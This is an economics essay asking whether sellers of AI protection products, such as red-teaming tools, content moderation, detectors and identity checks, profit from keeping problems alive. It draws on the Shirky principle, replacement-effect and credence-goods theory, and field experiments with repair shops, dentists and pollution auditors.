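# Do AI firms gain from the problems their products are sold to solve?

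## What it means for a firm to keep a problem alive

Many businesses earn their income from a problem. Dentists fill decayed teeth, antivirus companies block malicious software, and accountants prepare tax returns that their clients find too hard to do alone. Since the early 2020s, companies have built a similar business around artificial intelligence, selling software that defends AI systems against attack, screens their output, detects AI-generated text and images, or checks that an online account belongs to a real person. Some of these companies also build the AI systems that create the dangers. All such businesses raise the question of whether a seller who profits from a problem has any reason to want it solved, and whether that affects what the seller does.

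The simplest question is what happens to a company's income when the danger it sells protection against ends. The drug company Gilead Sciences, which sold drugs that cure hepatitis C, provides a rough measure. Its sales of them fell from $19 billion in 2015 to $3.7 billion in 2018, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. The cure accounts for only part of that fall. Gilead attributed the 2018 drop, from $9.1 billion the year before, to competition and lower prices as well as fewer new patients, though its *Year in Review 2018* also mentions the "curative nature" of the drugs. Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs argued more generally that year that one-time cures may be hard to reconcile with steady cash flow, as WHYY's *Are financial incentives holding back cures?* reports. Still, Gilead did sell the cure, and its sales show that a company can do very well by ending a problem even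 if it loses its market as a result.

Entrenchment is conduct by a seller that makes the problem its product is sold to solve last longer or grow larger than it otherwise would. A firm has a motive for entrenchment if it would lose income once the problem was solved, but it is much harder to find out whether the firm acts on that motive.

### The Shirky principle

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Clay Shirky, an American who writes about the internet and taught at New York University. On 14 March 2010, he told an audience at the South by Southwest conference in Austin that "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Barry Popik's *Institutions will try to preserve the problem* collects the tweets and the news report that recorded the line that day. A few weeks later Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave the idea its name in *The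 Shirky Principle*, a post on the blog The Technium.

Kelly also changed the claim. Shirky had institutions *trying* to preserve problems. Kelly wrote that companies and industries can become so dedicated to a problem that they often "inadvertently perpetuate" it, and by the end of the post claimed that every entity tends to prolong the problem it is solving. Kelly's example was the trade union. Workers formed unions to protect themselves from management, companies then felt they needed managers to deal with the unions, and the two came to depend on each other without anyone planning it. Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle*, an explanatory article on the saying, notes that Shirky's wording implies intention, Kelly's first wording rules it out, and Kelly's second leaves it open. Evidence for one version is not evidence for the others, because a company that misses a better solution while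 absorbed in its own product is acting quite differently from one that deliberately suppresses it.

The Shirky principle fails as a general law, because organisations do end the problems they treat. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a foundation against polio. It funded the work of Jonas Salk, whose vaccine was tested in a trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren in 1954 and licensed in April 1955. Cases then fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful, according to March of Dimes. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, found that donations began to drop by 1954, before the final trial results, when the foundation was presenting polio as nearly beaten. In 1958 the foundation announced a new mission, the prevention of birth defects. These proved harder to eliminate than a virus, which, as Dron notes, secured the programme's long-term future.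 The story could be read as support for Shirky, since the foundation did preserve itself, but it did so by taking up another problem rather than by prolonging polio.

Dentists are a second awkward case. Adding fluoride to public water is a fix at source, meaning that it removes the problem instead of protecting buyers one by one, as a product does. In *Equilibrium Effects of Public Goods*, the economists Ho and Neidell (2009) measured how fluoridation affected dentistry in American counties from 1974 to 1992, using physicians, whose work fluoride does not affect, as the comparison. A move from no fluoridated water to full coverage was associated with 9% fewer dental practices and nearly 25% fewer employees per practice. Yet Ho and Neidell note, citing the American Dental Association, that dentists generally support fluoridation.

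This is modest evidence of selflessness, because a professional body's position may not reflect the views of the dentists who lost business. Those dentists also had alternatives. Ho and Neidell found that fluoridation in one county raised the number of practices in neighbouring counties, and that some general dentists seem to have retrained as specialists. The polio charity likewise moved its volunteers and fundraising methods to a new cause. The principle is more plausible for a firm with one product and no other trade, because it has more to lose from a cure.

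### Five grades of conduct

"Keeping a problem alive" can describe anything from good luck to a crime. It helps to sort the conduct into five grades:

1. Gaining while doing nothing: a dentist fills more teeth in a town without fluoridated water.
2. Holding back a fix: patients accused Gilead of shelving a safer HIV drug to protect sales of an older one.
3. Blocking someone else's fix: a Canadian bus company asked regulators to shut down a carpooling website.
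4. Exaggerating the problem: a shop tells customers that their computers show signs of infection, whatever the scan found.
5. Causing the problem: the owners of a firm that defends websites attack websites themselves.

Only the middle of the list is hard to judge. The last item is clearly entrenchment, and it does happen. Paras Jha and Josiah White, who wrote the Mirai malware, also ran a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a website until it fails. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the pair attacked organisations and then either demanded money to stop or offered to sell them a defence. Both men pleaded guilty over Mirai. The Justice Department's announcement of the pleas described the attacks but didn't mention the protection company, so the evidence for the sales scheme comes from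 Krebs's reporting.

The culprit may also be an employee whose employer gains nothing. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026) describes Angelo Martino, whose job was to negotiate with criminals for companies whose data they had locked. Martino sold the clients' negotiating positions to the criminals and joined in attacks on other victims. A court sentenced him to 70 months in prison. His crimes are not evidence about his firm's business strategy.

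The same reward can also lead some people to go further than others in keeping a problem alive. Around 1902, the French authorities in Hanoi paid one cent per rat tail, according to a historian quoted by Effectiviology. Some residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, perhaps to breed. Others raised rats for the bounty.

A firm that exaggerates a danger can charge customers more without the danger itself growing, because they believe it is worse than it is. The example in the list is Office Depot, an American chain of office-supply shops. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, Office Depot's free "PC Health Check" asked customers four questions, such as whether the computer ran slowly. A single "yes" produced a report of malware symptoms or infection, whatever the scan found. Repairs could cost hundreds of dollars. One employee complained to management in 2012 about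 having to lie to customers, but the chain kept using the program until late 2016. Office Depot and its software supplier paid $35 million to settle in 2019, so no court tested the allegations.

The bus company is Shirky's own example, from the book *Cognitive Surplus*, and Effectiviology reproduces the passage. In May 2008 Trentway-Wagar petitioned Ontario's transport board against PickupPal, a site that matched drivers with passengers. Ontario law allowed carpooling only between home and work, within municipal boundaries and with the same driver each day, and PickupPal did not meet these conditions. The board ordered PickupPal to stop, but the public sided with the site, and the legislature changed the law within weeks. The petition was certainly an attempt to block a rival, but it is a less convincing example of preserving a problem, since people who share cars still need transport, and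 any business might use the law against a cheaper competitor. The tax-preparation companies that lobbied against free government filing are a better example, because free filing would remove the need for their product.

### An incentive is not an act

Holding back a fix is the hardest grade to establish, because from outside it looks much like an ordinary decision to spend money elsewhere. Gilead's HIV drugs are an example, and *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), the majority opinion of the California Supreme Court, sets out both sides. Gilead's first tenofovir drug, TDF, won approval in 2001, and patients blamed it for injuries to their kidneys, bones and teeth. The company tested a successor, TAF, in a 14-day trial with 30 people, dropped it in 2004, resumed work on it in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before the TDF patent expired.

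The patients alleged that Gilead had waited because TAF would reduce sales of TDF. Gilead replied that a clearly better drug would have attracted new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013, but that the early trial had shown no meaningful improvement. A drug that was no better would only have taken sales from the company's own product. The dates are consistent with both accounts. Both also rely on what economists call the replacement effect, Kenneth Arrow's point that a firm gains less from an innovation that destroys profits it already earns.

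On 3 August 2026 the court ruled for Gilead, holding that a drugmaker is not liable in negligence for delaying an allegedly safer drug that has not yet been through large trials or won approval. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, put the vote at 6–1 and the number of patients at about 24,000. The dissenting judge, Kelli Evans, called Gilead's conduct "morally blameworthy"; Groban answered that companies may have "morally neutral and socially valuable" reasons for such decisions. The majority did not have to decide why Gilead stopped, so the ruling leaves open whether the company acted in bad faith. It also covers only negligence law in one state. Deceiving customers or attacking their computers remains illegal whatever the firm's reasons.

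In medicine, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, define a conflict of interest by the risk of undue influence, whether or not actual bias or misconduct occurs. A hospital official who owns part of a supplier has a conflict even if every purchase is sound. Likewise, a company has a conflict of interest if it would lose money when a problem is fixed at its source. This is a reason to examine the company's decisions more closely, but it does not prove bad faith, and earning money from a problem is not in itself unlawful.

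### Three positions a seller can hold

A seller's control over a danger matters as much as what it earns. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares governments with protection rackets. Tilly calls someone who produces a danger and sells protection against it a racketeer, and someone who supplies needed protection but has little control over the danger a legitimate protector. He treats the difference as one of degree and admits to offering almost no evidence, so the essay is useful here for its vocabulary. Three positions follow from it, with one addition.

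A company may sell protection against a danger it did not create, such as a filter for fraudulent email. It can exaggerate the danger or lobby against a free alternative, but it usually cannot end the danger alone, so we can infer little about the company from the danger's persistence.

A seller may create part of the danger it sells protection against. Suppose a developer's AI model writes convincing fake reviews and the developer also sells software that spots them. Better safeguards in the model would reduce the need for the software. The developer still differs from Tilly's racketeer, who creates a threat in order to charge for its removal, because it sells the model for other purposes and the fake reviews are a by-product.

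A seller may also be the only one able to remove the danger, which is when its delay does the most damage. Gilead, for example, had held the exclusive right to develop tenofovir drugs for HIV since 1991, so no competitor could bring out TAF in its place.

### The AI products and their sellers

| Product | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Security and red-teaming tools | Block hostile instructions to an AI system or find flaws in code. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses | Specialists such as HiddenLayer; general security companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks; AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
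| Content moderation | Flags or removes abusive, illegal or unwanted posts, images and AI output | Hive and Microsoft, among others; OpenAI offers developers a free tool |
| Detectors | Estimate whether a machine made a text, image or recording | GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin for text; Reality Defender for faked audio and video |
| Watermarks | Place a hidden signal in AI output so that software can later recognise it | Mainly AI developers, who build them in and seldom sell them separately; Google's is called SynthID |
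| Identity checks | Confirm who a user is, or give proof of personhood: a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being | Persona and Jumio for documents and faces; World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, for personhood |

HiddenLayer and GPTZero sell protection against systems that other companies built. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also supply some of the protection, but they build AI models too, so they create part of the danger. Only they can make certain repairs, because an outsider cannot retrain a model whose inner workings its developer keeps private, or build a watermark into the way it generates text. Each developer can repair only its own products, however. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it without a watermark, so no single company could stop all machine-made fakes, though it could stop those made with its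 own products.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists can use theory to work out when a firm earns more from a lasting problem than from a cure, but not how many real firms are in that position. Experiments can establish causes, because researchers can present many sellers with the same fault, change one circumstance and compare what the sellers do. Such tests suit credence goods, which are services whose need or quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying, such as a repair or an audit. But the settings are small, and it is hard to generalize from a repair shop to a company that trains AI models.

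Internal documents are the best evidence of intent because they record what managers believed they were doing. They tend to become public through lawsuits and leaks, so they come mostly from firms already under suspicion. Court cases show the extreme. The Mirai case proves that a seller of protection can also be the attacker, but it doesn't show how common that is. Lobbying records show which rules a company asked for, but not why. A company that asks for rules requiring its own product may be working towards regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they regulate, or it may sincerely think the rules are necessary.

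Outsiders learn about the AI market mostly by observing who owns what, what firms charge, and which products they give away. These facts are good evidence of firms' incentives but seldom of their motives. A problem's persistence is also weak evidence of motive. Fraudsters and hackers change their methods as defences improve, so the problems they cause can last for years even if every seller is doing its best to end them.

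## Economic theory: when a lasting problem pays better than a cure

The economists Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder argued in *Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?* (2003) that a single vaccine sale could bring in as much as years of treatment, because a rational patient would pay as much up front as the future benefits are worth. People who suspect sellers of protection often argue that a company can sell a cure only once but a treatment every year, but a firm needs some further reason to prefer the lasting problem. Economists have described several such reasons, and competition removes only some of them.

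### The profits an invention replaces

Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect starts from the profits a firm already earns. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) asked whether a monopolist that already makes a product would gain more from inventing a cheaper way to make it than an outsider who licenses the invention to competing producers.

Suppose the monopolist earns $3 million a year with the old method and would earn $5 million with the new one. The invention is worth only $2 million a year to the monopolist, who already earns the other $3 million. The outsider has no existing income to lose, and if the new method is so cheap that even a monopoly price would undercut the old one, the outsider can set a royalty that brings in the full $5 million. An invention that cost the equivalent of $4 million a year would therefore be profitable for the outsider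 but not for the monopolist.

The outsider can't charge as much for a smaller improvement, because producers can go back to the old method and won't pay a royalty larger than the saving on each unit. Arrow proved that the outsider still gains more than a monopolist would, because competing producers sell more units and the saving applies to each one.

The result has limits. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its own market, and treated a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge as closer to competition. He also studied inventions that make production cheaper, not new products. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, found that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product that competes with the old one. In its model, a monopolist that would sell both products would gain more from the invention than a newcomer that would have to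 compete with the old product, provided the new one is better.

Arrow's monopolist gains less from a cheaper production method than a competitive firm would, but it still gains, so it would gladly accept the method for free. A firm has reason to suppress a free fix only if it would earn less afterwards, and cheaper production never has that effect in Arrow's model.

### Why a drug can earn more than a vaccine

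Kremer and Snyder describe a case in which the better remedy earns less. Out of 100 people, 10 are certain to catch a disease and the other 90 each have a 10% chance. Anyone who falls ill would pay $100,000 for a cure. One company can develop either a vaccine or a drug. Both work perfectly and cost nothing to make, and the company cannot charge people according to their risk.

The company has to sell the vaccine before anyone falls ill. At $100,000 only the 10 high-risk people buy it, and at $10,000 all 100 do. Either price brings in $1 million, and no other price brings in more. The company sells the drug after people fall ill. On average 19 do, the 10 who were certain to and 9 of the others, and each will pay $100,000, so the drug earns $1.9 million.

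The gap arises because people differ in their risk of falling ill, while everyone who does fall ill is willing to pay the same amount for treatment. If everyone had the same 19% risk, the company could charge all 100 people $19,000 each for the vaccine and would earn $1.9 million from either product.

The difference can lead the company to develop the wrong product. Suppose the drug costs slightly less than $1.9 million to develop and the vaccine slightly more than $1 million. The company will choose the drug because it would lose money on the vaccine, even though the vaccine would prevent the same harm for almost $900,000 less. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) works through this case with smaller sums and then adds more people at low risk. At the scale used here, another 900 people with a 1% risk would add $900,000 to the drug's income but nothing to the vaccine's,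 because the company would have to cut the vaccine's price to $1,000 to reach them.

Using American data, Kremer and Snyder estimated that an HIV vaccine would earn its maker 26% of what a drug would. The figure rises to 38% when they account for the lower incomes of people at higher risk. For HPV, a much more common virus, a vaccine would earn nearly as much as a drug. Kremer and Snyder also compared many diseases and found that those whose risk falls heavily on a few people were less likely to have a vaccine, by as much as 40 percentage points, but no less likely to have a drug. That pattern fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and vaccines for those diseases may be harder to make.

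The bias can also favor vaccines. A vaccine earns more than a drug if people face similar risks but find out only after infection how badly they will suffer, because before infection they all value protection about equally. Polio may be an example. Only about 0.5% of infections cause severe nerve damage, and polio has vaccines but no good drug. Kremer and Snyder accept that the science alone could explain this.

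The argument also applies to other kinds of protection. A company that cleans up after cyberattacks is like the drug maker because its customers already know they have a problem, while a company that prevents attacks has to persuade people who think they are unlikely targets. But the company in the model only invests elsewhere. This is at most a mild form of holding back a fix, since no one spreads the disease or hides a finished vaccine.

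### Buyers who cannot judge what they need

Unlike the patients in that model, buyers of repairs, audits and security often don't know what each product is worth to them. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such services credence goods in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a single model to explain why earlier studies of these markets reached such different conclusions.

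In the model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and cannot tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. The seller diagnoses the problem and can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one. The customer can detect only the first from the result, because the other two still leave the problem fixed.

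Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that prices alone will keep sellers honest, even a monopolist, under these conditions:

- Customers are alike in their likely needs and in what they would pay for a solution.
- A customer stays with the seller who made the diagnosis, for instance because a second one would cost too much.
- Either the customer can verify which treatment the seller supplied, or the seller is liable if the treatment is too weak for the problem. Both may hold.

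How this works depends on which half of the last condition holds. Suppose a small repair costs a mechanic $100 to carry out and a large one costs $500. If the mechanic charges $150 and $600, the profit is $50 on the small repair and $100 on the large one, so the mechanic has a reason to recommend the large repair for every car. Customers who see the prices can work this out and will pay less for the mechanic's advice. At $150 and $550, the profit is $50 either way, and the mechanic has no reason to lie. Sellers choose equal mark-ups because honest advice is worth more to customers.

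If customers cannot see which repair they got but the mechanic is liable for failures, charging one price for all repairs has the same effect. When a quarter of cars need the large repair, competition pushes the single price down to the average cost of $200. The mechanic does the cheapest repair that works and gains nothing by exaggerating the problem.

These results hold only if customers know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption, and if sellers choose honesty whenever cheating pays no better. If customers differ, a monopolist may give some of them honest advice and sell others an expensive treatment without a proper diagnosis. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, found that overprovision arises mainly when customers differ in how much it costs to serve them properly. Balafoutas (2020) reviews experiments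 that test the model.

If customers can neither verify the treatment nor hold the seller liable, the model predicts that the seller will always supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Security products can come close to this case. A driver whose car won't start knows at once that the repair was bad, but a company with weak protection may go a year without an attack and conclude that the product worked. The danger then lasts because sellers do too little about it, even though no one planned to preserve it.

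### Versions made worse on purpose

A maker may also withhold protection from buyers who know exactly what they are getting. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) showed in *Damaged Goods* that manufacturers may deliberately damage some of their goods to charge different customers different prices. McAfee (2007) gives the example in *Pricing Damaged Goods* of a DVD player that Sharp Electronics offered in two versions. Sharp made the lesser one by hiding a control.

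The practice can leave everyone better off, even though it sounds spiteful. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that ten demanding buyers value a program at $100 and ten casual buyers value it at $40. If the maker sells only one version, it earns the most by charging $100 and selling only to the demanding buyers, for a total of $1,000. Now suppose it adds a weakened version worth $45 to the demanding buyers and $35 to the casual ones. It charges $34 for this version and cuts the price of the full one to $88. The casual buyers now get a program, the demanding buyers save $12 each, and the maker earns $1,220.

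But the maker now has a reason to keep the basic version weak. If the demanding buyers valued an improved basic version at $80 and it still sold for $34, they would pay no more than $54 for the full version. Likewise, a maker whose basic version lacked a safeguard would earn less from its premium version if it added the safeguard to the basic one too.

McAfee's analysis applies to companies with market power. If a company lacks that power, a competitor could sell the full program to casual buyers for $35, only $1 more than the weakened version, and take all of that version's customers. The claim that everyone gains also covers only the buyers and the seller. If criminals can take over a poorly protected computer and use it to attack other people, some of the harm from the weakened version falls on people who never bought it.

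### Protectors, racketeers and distrust

A maker that leaves out a safeguard falls somewhere between Charles Tilly's racketeer, who creates the danger, and his legitimate protector, who does not control it. Drawing on the economic historian Frederic Lane, Tilly also gives the example of a prince who can keep order for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute, and argued that its size depends partly on who owns the protection business. Citizens who truly controlled their government would want tribute kept low, while a self-interested king would want as much as possible.

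Lane and Tilly were mainly concerned with protection against violence. The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied similar reasoning to trust. *Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta, 1993) treats the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Sicilians could not rely on the courts or the police, and often could not rely on each other, so a man with a reputation for violence could charge for guaranteeing a deal. In *Mafia*, Gambetta (2000) argues that the mafia both profited from this distrust and reinforced it. He adds that protection against real threats was often very hard to tell from protection against threats the mafia had created.

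Guarantors profit most when buyers and sellers trust them but not each other. If every deal went well, buyers and sellers might learn to trust each other and stop paying for the guarantee. Mafiosi may therefore sometimes have an interest in arranging a bad deal, as the blog Crooked Timber (2004) summarises Gambetta's point. They cannot do this too often, because nobody would pay a guarantor whose deals always failed.

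How far this applies to ordinary companies is debatable. A lawful company cannot keep out rivals by force, as Gambetta's mafiosi did, so it would have more trouble retaining customers after a run of bad deals. But the incentive to preserve some distrust does not depend on violence.

Sales of protection can also increase demand for it without anyone planning this. According to *Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights*, a study of the mafia's origins, each Sicilian landowner who bought protection deflected thieves onto the neighbours, who then had more reason to buy it too. Buying protection was sensible for each landowner, yet landowners as a class could end up worse off than if none had bought it. A vaccine, by contrast, reduces demand for more vaccine by slowing the spread of a disease, which Kremer and Snyder give as a second reason why vaccines may earn less than drugs.

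### An invented example

In this invented example, a company sells an AI system to 1,000 businesses. Each business has a 10% chance every year of losing $100,000 to attackers who exploit a flaw in the system, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year per business and $10 million a year in total.

The company also sells a security add-on that removes 80% of the risk and costs nothing to supply. The add-on is worth $8,000 a year to a customer who understands the danger. The company charges $6,000 a year for it and sells it to 600 customers, earning $3.6 million a year. The other 400 customers underestimate the risk, doubt that the product works, or have no budget for it.

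The company could instead fix the flaw, which would remove the entire risk for everyone and make the add-on unnecessary. Whether the fix is profitable depends on what customers can check.

| | Company's yearly income from safety | Customers' expected yearly losses from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the add-on | $3.6 million | $5.2 million |
| Repairs the flaw; buyers can verify it | Up to $10 million, through higher prices | None |
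| Repairs the flaw; buyers cannot verify it | Nothing | None |

If customers can verify that the system is safe, each would pay up to $10,000 a year more for it. The company would give up $3.6 million a year but could gain as much as $10 million, so it should make the repair unless the work is very expensive. If customers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, they won't pay extra, and the company would lose $3.6 million a year by making the repair, even if the work were free. Arrow's model leaves out this second case, where an improvement makes the firm worse off. The result would change if the company had to pay for its customers' losses.

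Most real buyers fall in between, because they only partly believe what a seller tells them. The company breaks even when it can raise its prices by $3,600 per customer, or 36% of what the repair is worth to them. Anything that makes the add-on more profitable raises that threshold, which is Arrow's replacement effect again. If all 1,000 customers paid the full $8,000, the add-on would bring in $8 million, and the repair could add at most $2 million.

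The company could also gain by exaggerating the risk. A customer who believed it was 20% a year would value the add-on at $16,000 instead of $8,000, even though the number of attacks hadn't changed.

### Rivals, reputation and joint lobbying

So far the company in the example has had no competitors. Suppose a rival offers an equally good system without the flaw, at the same basic price. Like Arrow's outsider, the rival has no add-on income to protect. Customers with the add-on pay $6,000 for it and still expect to lose $2,000 a year to attacks, so they would save $8,000 by switching. The other 400 would save $10,000. If buyers can verify the rival's claim, the first company stands to lose both the $3.6 million and everything it earns from the system unless it repairs the flaw.

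Makers can also worsen a product by shortening its life so that customers have to replace it. Economists have long studied this practice, called planned obsolescence. Grout and Park observe that earlier explanations of it also depended on some monopoly power, so economists almost always studied it in monopolies.

Competition weakens the replacement effect, but it does not help a vaccine maker collect what its vaccine is worth. In Kremer and Snyder's example, a newcomer with no drug to protect would still earn only $1 million from the vaccine, so it would not spend $1.1 million developing it. Kremer and Snyder also proved that the greatest possible loss to society is at least as large with several potential competitors as with one, because development may cost so much that only one firm enters. In the invented example, too, a rival's repair wins customers only if they can tell that it works.

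Reputation is another restraint. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain how a seller may keep its promises because it would lose profitable future sales by cheating. Suppose the company in the example earns another $20 million a year from the AI system, and would lose a full year's income if customers learned that it had held back a free repair. Hiding the repair brings in an extra $3.6 million but puts $23.6 million at risk, so it no longer pays if the chance of exposure is above about 15%.

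The chance of being caught depends on what the company does. Attacking a customer's computers or faking a scan result leaves evidence. Keeping a repair low on a list of engineering tasks leaves very little, and the company can often give a respectable reason for the delay. Concern for its reputation should therefore deter a seller much more from causing a problem than from neglecting one. A monopolist also has less to fear from exposure, since angry customers can't switch to a competitor.

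Competing firms could escape these pressures by agreeing to hold back a repair. But such an agreement would usually break competition law, and each firm would be tempted to make the repair anyway and take the others' customers. Lobbying avoids both problems because it is generally legal, and a rule that blocks a free public repair applies to every firm, so none can gain by acting alone.

Firms also have a financial reason to act together. Ten competing firms might each earn $3.6 million a year from similar add-ons, and a government plan for a free repair would end all those sales. If a campaign to stop the plan cost $10 million, no firm would pay for it alone to save one year's income of $3.6 million. Together, though, they would lose $36 million that year, so each would gain by contributing $1 million.

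Each firm would still prefer to let the other nine pay, and a competitor that sells no add-on might lobby for the free repair. Joint campaigns are therefore easier to organise in an industry with a few large sellers or an established trade association. On this reasoning, entrenchment is more likely to come from a monopolist or a group of firms lobbying together than from one firm acting alone in a competitive market. A dominant firm may not need allies, since a company that earned $30 million of the $36 million would gain by paying for the whole campaign itself.

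## Experiments and statistics: repairers, auditors and compliance firms

Theory predicts that sellers will cheat customers who can't judge what they need, unless something makes honesty profitable. Economists have tested this by giving real sellers problems whose answers the researchers already knew or could check. In these tests, people who sold repairs or treatment often diagnosed too many problems, while inspectors paid by the companies they inspected reported too few.

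### Computers with one broken part

Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe an experiment they ran with a colleague in Austria. They bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one of the two memory modules in each so the machine would not start. The fault produced a clear error message that any competent technician should have recognised. Undercover customers then took the computers to 61 repair shops, roughly a quarter of the country's total. Every customer asked for a bill, and at randomly chosen shops the customer added that it was for an insurance company.

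That remark raised the average price from €70 to €129. The researchers asked their university's IT department to inspect the repaired machines, and compared its findings with the bills. About a third of the increase came from needless repairs and parts, which shops sold only to customers who had mentioned insurance. The other two thirds, about €40, came from charges for working time. Replacing a memory module takes 10 to 15 minutes, yet shops charged insured customers for about half an hour more than the others. When the researchers surveyed repair shops about such bills, the main explanation was that insured customers care less about the cost.

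The random assignment makes this strong evidence that insurance caused the higher bills. The experiment covers only one kind of fault in one country, and only 58 prices, because three shops declared the computer beyond repair. It also measures the effect of mentioning insurance, so it doesn't show that repairers cheat everyone. Selling a needless part exaggerates the problem, whereas padding the hours is ordinary overbilling, and neither makes computers break down more often.

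Other experiments had similar results. In 400 undercover taxi rides in Athens, drivers were about 17% more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that an employer would reimburse them, but did not take them on longer detours. In China, the economist Lu randomly varied what doctors were told about whether a patient had insurance and whether the patient would buy the prescribed drugs from them. Doctors who expected a share of the spending wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured patients. Doctors who would earn nothing treated both groups alike, so a wish to give insured patients better care can't explain the difference.

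### A patient who needed no filling

Swiss dentists can seldom excuse a large bill by saying that an insurer will pay, as a repair shop might, because adult patients pay for almost all dental care themselves. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. The patient, a man in his twenties, had a small spot of decay between two teeth that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against drilling in such a case, and four dentists who examined him for the researchers agreed. At each visit, he showed the same X-ray and asked for a diagnosis.

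Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they identified at least 13 different teeth to fill.

Disagreement on that scale could come from poor diagnosis as well as from greed. Dentists who recommended fillings could see the patient after an average of 6.2 working days, compared with 9.8 for the rest. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of a needless recommendation, as we would expect if dentists with free appointments look for work to fill them. Neither the number of other dentists nearby nor a dentist's general price level made a measurable difference.

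The patient's clothes mattered too. He received needless recommendations at 17 of 45 visits when dressed as a student with an old backpack, and at 9 of 45 when wearing a good suit and an expensive watch. Gottschalk and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference but point out that diagnostic error alone could not produce it. At the other 90 visits, the patient mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to an online advice service. The rate at those visits was 27% whatever he wore, and the overall effect of mentioning the service was too small to distinguish from chance.

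An actual second opinion would have been more useful. The researchers calculated that a patient advised to have a filling would save money on average by paying another 93 francs for a second diagnosis, if the chance of needing a filling was initially below 47%.

The link with waiting times is only a correlation. Dentists with poor judgement may have more free appointments because patients avoid them. One patient also can't represent all dental care. Still, the dentists who recommended fillings were exaggerating the problem, whether or not they knew it. Their advice could have harmed the patient as well as inflated the bill, because a needless filling can raise the risk of later decay. A dentist who exaggerates a problem may therefore also make it worse, though the experiment can't show whether any dentist wanted that.

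### What keeps sellers honest

Most dentists in Zurich gave the right advice, and most taxi drivers in Athens charged the right fare, even to foreigners who plainly didn't know the city. In an earlier experiment with 348 rides, drivers overcharged foreign passengers 23% of the time and Greek passengers 6% of the time. The drivers would probably never see the foreigners again, so fear of losing a customer can't explain why they charged them honestly on the other 77% of rides.

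Reputation had little effect on American garages in an experiment by the economist Schneider. In 91 undercover visits, he presented a car with a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light. Mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs about 30% of the time, and missed at least one of the real defects about 80% of the time. On some visits the customer claimed to live nearby and want a regular mechanic, while on others he claimed to be moving away soon and had boxes in the back of the car. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70, but did not change which repairs mechanics recommended or how much they charged for them.

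Laboratory experiments can more directly test the rules that theory recommends. In one with 936 participants, which Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe, some played sellers who knew what each buyer needed, and others played buyers who did not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model predicts that either of two rules will be enough: making sellers liable for treatment that is too weak, or banning them from charging for more than they supplied. In the experiment, only liability worked, producing 84% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 16% under the ban and 18% with no rule.

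The model fails here because its sellers care only about money and are honest whenever cheating would earn them no more. In a follow-up with 128 people, fewer than a quarter behaved that way. Some were generous, which helps explain why the market without rules did not collapse as predicted. Others were spiteful or disliked seeing buyers do better than they did, and treated buyers badly even when they gained nothing by it. A duty to fix the problem protects buyers from both greedy and spiteful sellers, at least where someone can verify that the problem is gone.

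When buyers in the experiment could choose among four competing sellers, prices fell and the share of possible trades that took place rose from 45% to 73%. But sellers also undersupplied more often, in 73% of cases instead of 53%, so the total gains hardly changed. The sellers in these games were students playing for small sums. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 96 car mechanics, the rules had much the same effects, though the mechanics were at first more inclined to do unnecessary work.

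### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike mechanics and dentists, who sell the treatment for whatever they find, auditors sell only the finding, usually to the company they inspect. The Indian state of Gujarat has used such auditors since 1996, when its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire private firms to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

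Nobody trusted the audit reports under the old system, although its rules looked strict. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the required tests cost considerably more at most of them, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings. The regulator gave the reports little attention. Factory owners even went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports, but they lost.

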